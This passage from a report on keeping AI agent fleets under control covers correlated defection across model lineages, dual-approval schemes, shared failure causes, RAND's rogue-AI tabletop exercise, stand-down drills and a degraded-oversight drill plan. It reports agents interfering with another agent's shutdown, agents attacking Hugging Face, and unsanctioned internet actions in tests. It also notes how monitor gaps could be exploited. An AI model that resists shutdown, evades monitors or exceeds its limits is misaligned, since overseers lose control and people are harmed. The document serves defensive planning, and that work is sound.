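Testers could get more direct evidence by letting models from several lineages choose when to act in the same series of simulated crises. If two models each acted in 50 of 1,000 periods, they would act in the same period 2.5 times on average by chance (50 × 50 / 1,000). Doing so 25 times would suggest that they respond to the same signal. The models should have no way to communicate in this test, so that any overlap beyond chance comes from the signal. A second test could let them exchange messages, as the Hugging Face agents did.

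### The arithmetic for four lineages

A company might use agents from four lineages, each with a 5% chance of defecting in a given crisis. If a disaster requires all four to defect, and they do so independently, the chance of disaster is 0.05⁴, or about 6 in a million.

If 30% of each lineage's risk comes from a shared cause that makes all four defect together, that cause operates in 0.3 × 5% = 1.5% of crises. The chance of disaster is then about 1.5%, roughly 2,400 times higher than if the lineages defected independently. The 30% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. With 10% the chance would be 0.5%, and with 60% it would be 3%.

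If one defector is enough for a disaster, using four independent lineages makes the company less safe. The chance that at least one defects is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, compared with 5% for a single lineage. The table, which also covers the cases in between, assumes that all agents of one lineage defect together. In the last column, each lineage has a separate risk of about 3.6%, so its total risk is still 5%.

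| Lineages that must defect for a disaster | Whole fleet from one lineage | Four independent lineages | Four lineages with a 30% shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 5% | 18.5% | 14.8% |
| Any two | 5% | 1.4% | 2.2% |
| Any three | 5% | 0.05% | 1.5% |
| All four | 5% | 0.0006% | 1.5% |

Mixing lineages therefore helps when several would have to defect to cause harm, but hurts when one is enough. No company should rely on the 0.0006% estimate for joint defection. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot establish independence when failures are extremely rare. To be 95% confident that joint defection was this unlikely, a company would have to go through about 480,000 crises without seeing it.

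Some harm is proportional to the number of agents that defect. If four independent lineages each run a quarter of a hospital's wards and can damage only those, the chance of some damage is nearly four times as high as with one lineage running every ward. But most incidents affect only a quarter of the wards, so the hospital loses the same number of wards on average. Mixing lineages is still worthwhile if losing every ward at once is more than four times as bad as losing a quarter of them. That will often be true, because after a partial loss the remaining wards can take in some of the patients.

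### Dividing authority

To benefit from a mixed fleet, a company has to prevent any one lineage from doing great harm alone. An agent from one lineage could prepare a large payment and an agent from another could approve it. The bank would refuse any payment that lacked both signatures. Deleting backups or changing the monitoring code could also require agents from two lineages. As with leases, the service that carries out the action has to enforce the rule.

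The second agent should also see the invoice and the supplier's record, not a message from the first agent arguing for the payment. Otherwise a defecting first agent might persuade or mislead the second. The two agents should make different mistakes, since a similar model would be more likely to approve a payment that the first had got wrong.

Requiring two approvals creates a different weakness, because either lineage can then do harm by refusing. If each independently has a 5% chance of defecting, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one will defect and be able to block the hospital's drug orders. For work that mustn't stop, a person should be able to give the missing approval, or repeat orders of essentials could need only one approval.

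### Choosing lineages that differ

Ideally, the lineages would have different suppliers, training data and training methods. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that having different suppliers is weak evidence that models are independent, because companies train on much of the same public text, start from common base models and use the same tests. A buyer can ask each developer which base model it started from and whether it used another company's model to produce training data, but the developer may refuse to answer or may not fully know.

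The buyer can also measure how often two models fail on the same tasks. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the excess of shared failures was about three times as large for the most similar pair of different models as for the least similar pair. A hospital could give each candidate the same few hundred tasks, including some from simulated crises, and choose a pair that seldom fails together. This would reduce shared error but might do nothing about shared defection, which has to be checked with the kind of timing test described above.

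### Common causes outside the models

Very different models can still fail together if they depend on the same infrastructure. Chen reached all 67 models through one service, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to the companies that run them. A fault at OpenRouter could have cut off all 21 providers. Similarly, if four model lineages share a cloud host that is down 1% of the time, all four will be unavailable together at least 1% of the time.

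Shared credentials are more dangerous, because an agent that obtains an administrator's password may be able to control the other lineages without having to persuade them. Like a reserve version, each lineage needs its own keys, and none should be able to change another's instructions. Shared software needs the same attention, since a single faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

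Shared instructions are easier to overlook as a cause of joint failure. NASA (2022) lists missing requirements, wrong data and operator error among the common causes of software failure, and Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures they found to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. If a hospital tells all its agents to "keep essential services running" in an emergency, four lineages may misread the instruction in the same way. Having a second person write separate instructions for the second lineage would help a little. It would help more if staff tested the wording on all the models beforehand to see whether the models agree on which services are essential.

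### The price of variety

Shape of Code notes that writing *N* versions of a program used to cost about *N* times as much as writing one, and that language models have made the extra versions far cheaper. Splitting a fleet's existing work among four lineages need not take much more computing than giving it all to one. But each lineage needs its own tests, instructions, staged releases and trained staff, so every added lineage raises costs. Having two models check the same action takes extra computing each time.

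A company may also have to accept a weaker model to get variety. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives an example in which a varied group of models with an average accuracy of 72% gets a question right while a group averaging 81% gets it wrong, because nearly all the stronger models make the same error. The example doesn't show how often this happens. In the study of Colombian law, the hospital's lawyers would have done better to ask only the best of the 15 models.

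A weaker model isn't necessarily more likely to defect, but a less trustworthy one is a problem in some roles. If the four lineages were independent and the fourth had a 10% chance of defecting instead of 5%, the chance of at least one defection would rise from 18.5% to about 23%. A company could still use the fourth lineage to approve another lineage's payments, where it can't do much alone, and keep it away from any task in which a single defector could cause harm.

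The shared cause also limits how many lineages are worth paying for. Under the 30% assumption, a company could reduce the chance of disaster from 5% to about 1.6% by using two lineages and ensuring that a disaster can't happen unless both defect. Using four and requiring all four to defect would reduce it only to 1.5%. For most companies, two carefully chosen lineages are probably enough, with a third available for essential work if one has to be shut down.

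## Crisis exercises and stand-down drills

A company can prepare a reserve model, a safe state and a list of people who may order a stop, and still find in a crisis that nobody knows how to use them. The two main ways to rehearse are tabletop exercises, in which people talk through what they would do in an imaginary crisis, and drills, in which they carry out those actions.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

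In spring 2025, the American research organisation RAND began running a two-hour tabletop exercise in which rogue AI agents attack the United States. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs with different participants. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

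In the first stage, a cyberattack had hit driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible.

The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted a coalition that included China, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. The last two responses would be hard to pursue at the same time as the first, because they rely on China's cooperation.

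The players therefore also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. An AI operator could prepare a list of such steps. A hospital whose agents start making odd payments may not know whether the cause is a thief, a bug or the agents themselves, but it should pause payments to new suppliers in all three cases.

In the second stage, set a week later, the players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories, and they did not communicate. All four groups wanted to counterattack but weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

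Every group wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but doubted that the government could. The players didn't know which systems were most vulnerable, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's broad list of critical sectors instead. The government would also have needed the owners of the affected networks to tell it what the agents were doing. One group pointed out that agents this widespread would probably have compromised the communications needed to organise any response.

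### What the role-play left out

Seventeen of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The third run had one official among 12 people, and only the fourth consisted entirely of officials. RAND also looked for people who worked on AI policy or were interested in it, so a real committee might understand the problem less well.

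RAND's analysts decided from written notes which issues mattered most, and they changed the scenario slightly between runs. That was fine for the exercise's purpose of collecting ideas, but four runs can't show how often a real government would make a particular choice.

The bigger limitation for a study of weakened oversight is that the players' own oversight was intact. The whole committee was in the room, an expert briefed it, and the players never had to manage without the secure communications they said they needed. No one had to carry out their advice either. If a player recommended shutting down a type of robot and doing so would take nine days, the exercise would not have revealed the delay.

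RAND and its partners have since used the same method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members in each exercise (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, 2026). In April 2026, the US Army rehearsed almost the opposite problem, bringing together 14 companies to discuss how AI agents could help fend off continuous cyberattacks during a crisis in the Indo-Pacific (Axios, *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, 2026). A harder exercise would combine the two by making players decide whether to stop their own defending agents in the middle of an attack.

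### Stand-down drills

In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. The organisation should run the drill before giving the agents access to its systems.

The check has to cover the harness, the software that connects an AI model to files, accounts and tools. A model may reply that it has stopped while its harness still gives it access. The drill should also test agents as a team, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together, as it might have with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In a laboratory study summarised in Financial Express' *AI 'kill switch' explained*, agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3% of the multi-agent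 runs and 8.4% of the control runs.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky sets out a drill for a broadband company. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless changes, including a queued message to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws permission halfway through. Someone then checks independently, without treating a green light on a dashboard as evidence, whether the queued actions stopped, the agent's credentials became invalid, any tasks it had handed to other agents ended, and the logs recorded it all.

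The drill also needs a time limit. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* argues that people must be able to stop an unauthorised action "within the time the mission requires", and keep essential work going without the AI. One of its examples is an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute, where agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on Tuesday 28 July 2026, then ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. OpenAI had taken far longer to begin stopping its agents nine days earlier, though that was a Sunday.

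These proposals would reveal many faults in the mechanisms for stopping agents, but as described they assume that an authorised person is present, knows there is a problem and can send the order.

### A warning scale with half the staff missing

Before anyone orders a stop, they have to judge how serious the situation is. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, propose a scale for this based on how intelligence agencies watch for signs of war. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline of zero and tracks seven kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without permission.

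| Level | Main conditions, shortened |
|---|---|
| 0 | No warning behaviour seen anywhere |
| 1 | Seen only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings of the same behaviour |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents with measurable harm, or systems that operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms |
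| 5 | Controls broken, corrections ineffective and harm on a large scale |

The scale gives engineers and executives a common vocabulary, but it would be hard to use with half the staff missing. Levels 2 to 4 depend on how many incidents people have found and whether those incidents form a pattern. Suppose three agents misbehave in different departments, and staff must recognise at least two of the incidents to see a pattern. If a full team has an 80% chance of recognising each incident, it has about a 90% chance of seeing the pattern. If half the team has a 40% chance of recognising each incident, its chance of seeing the pattern is about 35%. The warning level could therefore stay low because too few staff were there to recognise the incidents. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that deceptive AI behaviour may go unnoticed for long periods where there is conflict, political instability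 or weak oversight.

The levels can also be ambiguous. The Hugging Face attack began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but the agents operated far outside their limits and broke into another company, which suggests Level 4. Experts could settle this in an afternoon, but a tired deputy at 3 a.m. needs something simpler. The scale also doesn't include an action for each level.

An operator could give that deputy three questions. Did every monitor catch its latest test example? Do the bank's and suppliers' records show that the agents stayed within their limits? Did the last order to stop an agent work completely? If any answer is "no" or "I can't tell", the agents would go into their safe state. This would cause some false alarms, but a staff shortage would make the response more cautious. The full scale would still be useful afterwards, and for following trends across the industry.

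### Bank stress tests

Bank regulators have long tested banks by assuming bad conditions in advance. Each year the US Federal Reserve publishes a scenario for a severe recession and estimates how much the largest banks would lose in it, whether or not anyone thinks that recession is likely. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose by 5.9 percentage points to 10%, house prices fell by 33%, commercial property prices by 30% and share prices by about half. The Fed estimated that the 22 banks it tested would lose nearly $550 billion. Their combined capital, which absorbs losses, would fall from 13.4% to 11.6% of their risk-weighted assets, still above the 4.5% minimum.

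An AI regulator could copy much of this. It could specify that half the reviewers are missing for three days and the usual phones don't work, and set a numerical pass mark before the test. But a bank's result comes from a calculation, and nobody has a reliable formula for how a night shift behaves when its manager is missing, so for AI, people have to act out at least part of the scenario.

A well-known criticism of stress tests is that banks learn to game them. The economists Paul Glasserman and Gowtham Tangirala compared the 2013 and 2014 tests and found that, for banks in both, the losses projected in one year were almost perfectly correlated with those projected in the other. A bank that can predict its result can arrange its business to do well in the test without becoming much safer. The Fed long kept the details of its models secret, partly for this reason. In October 2025 it proposed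 publishing them, which would let outsiders check its work but could make the tests easier to game.

A familiar scenario can also distract from other dangers. The 2022 test assumed that short-term interest rates would stay near zero. A year later, Silicon Valley Bank failed after rates rose sharply and its bonds lost value. The bank was not yet subject to the test, but the scenario would have been poorly suited to revealing its exposure to rising rates.

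An AI operator would learn to prepare for the particular drills it expects, too. If the organisers always remove the night supervisor, the operator will train a deputy to do that one job very well. The organisers could instead list ten things that might go wrong and draw three at random, which gives 120 combinations. The operator would then find it easier to get good at coping in general than to prepare for each combination. But results would be hard to compare from year to year, so the operator could alternate between a fixed scenario and a random one.

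### A drill with degraded oversight

Suppose a group of ten hospitals uses 200 AI agents to order supplies. Four people plan a drill and keep the plan on paper so the agents can't read it. Staff know the drill will happen within the next three months. The organisers pick the hour at random, so it will probably fall at night or on a weekend.

Shortly before it starts, the organisers tell the on-call engineer and the head of operations not to answer anyone. They also block the company's chat service and its usual phone numbers for everyone taking part. The rest might go like this:

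| Time | What the organisers do | What they want to find out |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Switch off one of the two monitors | Does anyone notice that its signal has stopped? |
| 02:20 | Send a false alarm about a supplier that really has changed its bank account | Does this occupy the only person available? |
| 02:40 | Have five test agents exceed their spending limits, with some orders queued and some tasks handed to other agents | Does anyone notice, and can a deputy order a stop? |
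| After the stop | Leave staff to move one hospital's essential orders to the reserve model | Does the reserve still work, and does someone know how to start it? |
| 08:00 | Ask staff to restart the main agents | Do they find the cause first and get valid approvals? |

The organisers should score staff on how quickly they resolve the false alarm and whether it delays them in noticing the real problem. They shouldn't penalise staff for pausing the agent, which is a reasonable response if nobody can confirm the new bank account.

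The five test agents send their orders to dummy suppliers, so they can't waste money. The reserve model, however, should do real work for one hospital, because otherwise staff won't discover which supplies it fails to order. That involves some risk, so someone who knows the hospital's needs should check the orders before they go out.

Switching off a monitor for a drill creates a real gap in oversight that a hostile agent might use. The organisers should keep a second copy of the monitor running that only they can see. They also need a code word that ends the drill immediately, and staff should treat any problem as real until they hear it. Otherwise, staff could mistake a real attack for part of the drill.

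Practicing the restart in a drill is worth the extra hours, given how quickly OpenAI's restart in July went wrong. The drill should follow the company's own rule on who may order a restart, with one of the usual approvers absent.

### Measuring the result

The organisers need four measures, and they should define each one before the drill.

The time to detect starts at the first unauthorised action and ends when a person recognises the problem or an automatic rule restricts the agents. An alert that arrives on a blocked phone doesn't count as detection. The time to stop starts at detection and ends when the last action takes effect, including queued orders and tasks handed to other agents. That end time should come from the suppliers' records.

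To measure the authority left active, the organisers try to use every credential the agents held and count the ones that still work. Services lost are the essential tasks that nobody completed in time, whether an agent, the reserve or a person should have done them. These invented results compare a degraded drill with one on an ordinary weekday:

| Measure | Ordinary weekday | Degraded drill |
|---|---|---|
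| Time to detect | 4 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Time to stop | 6 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Credentials still working an hour after the stop order | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 |
| Essential orders missed | 2 of 300 | 30 of 300 |

If the agents could have spent $5,000 an hour, the company would have lost about $800 on the weekday and $12,000 in the degraded drill. With a limit of $10,000 set in advance, it passes the first and fails the second. These dollar figures don't include all the harm, since thirty missed orders might include insulin. A company that watched only the first three measures could also improve its score by shutting everything down at the slightest doubt.

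The six credentials that still work also need to be reviewed individually. Five might let an agent read stock lists until noon, while the sixth lets it approve payments indefinitely. A report that only gave the share of credentials that had stopped working, 95%, would not show that an agent could still approve payments.

Someone outside the company should check the results. An executive order that California's governor signed in September 2026 calls for recommendations on emergency shutdown mechanisms for the most advanced models, and for continuing independent checks that these mechanisms work.

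### What a pass would not prove

A pass is weak statistical evidence. If a company passes four drills in a row, its true failure rate could still be as high as 53%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10% would take 29 consecutive passes, or more than 14 years at two drills a year. By then the company would have replaced its models many times and most of its staff at least once. A failure is more informative because it usually reveals something the company can fix, such as a credential with no expiry date.

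The drill also uses agents that misbehave on instruction and then stop unless a fault in the system keeps them going. According to Axios, researchers do not yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them. A company that can't stop cooperative agents can't stop hostile ones either, but passing the drill doesn't show that it could. For that, the company would also need tests in which the AI chooses when to misbehave.

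A drill tests the company's own copies of a model. If the same model is misbehaving at a thousand other companies, stopping 200 agents in ten hospitals won't protect those hospitals from the copies running elsewhere.

People in a drill are also safe. The missing engineer is at home with her phone off, and everyone expects normal life to resume by lunchtime. The exhausted staff at Chernobyl in 2022 worked under very different conditions. A company could run a week-long drill with a reduced team, and it would probably learn more from the sixth night than the first. But it can't ethically make its staff afraid for their families, so it can't use a drill to test how well they oversee AI in that state.
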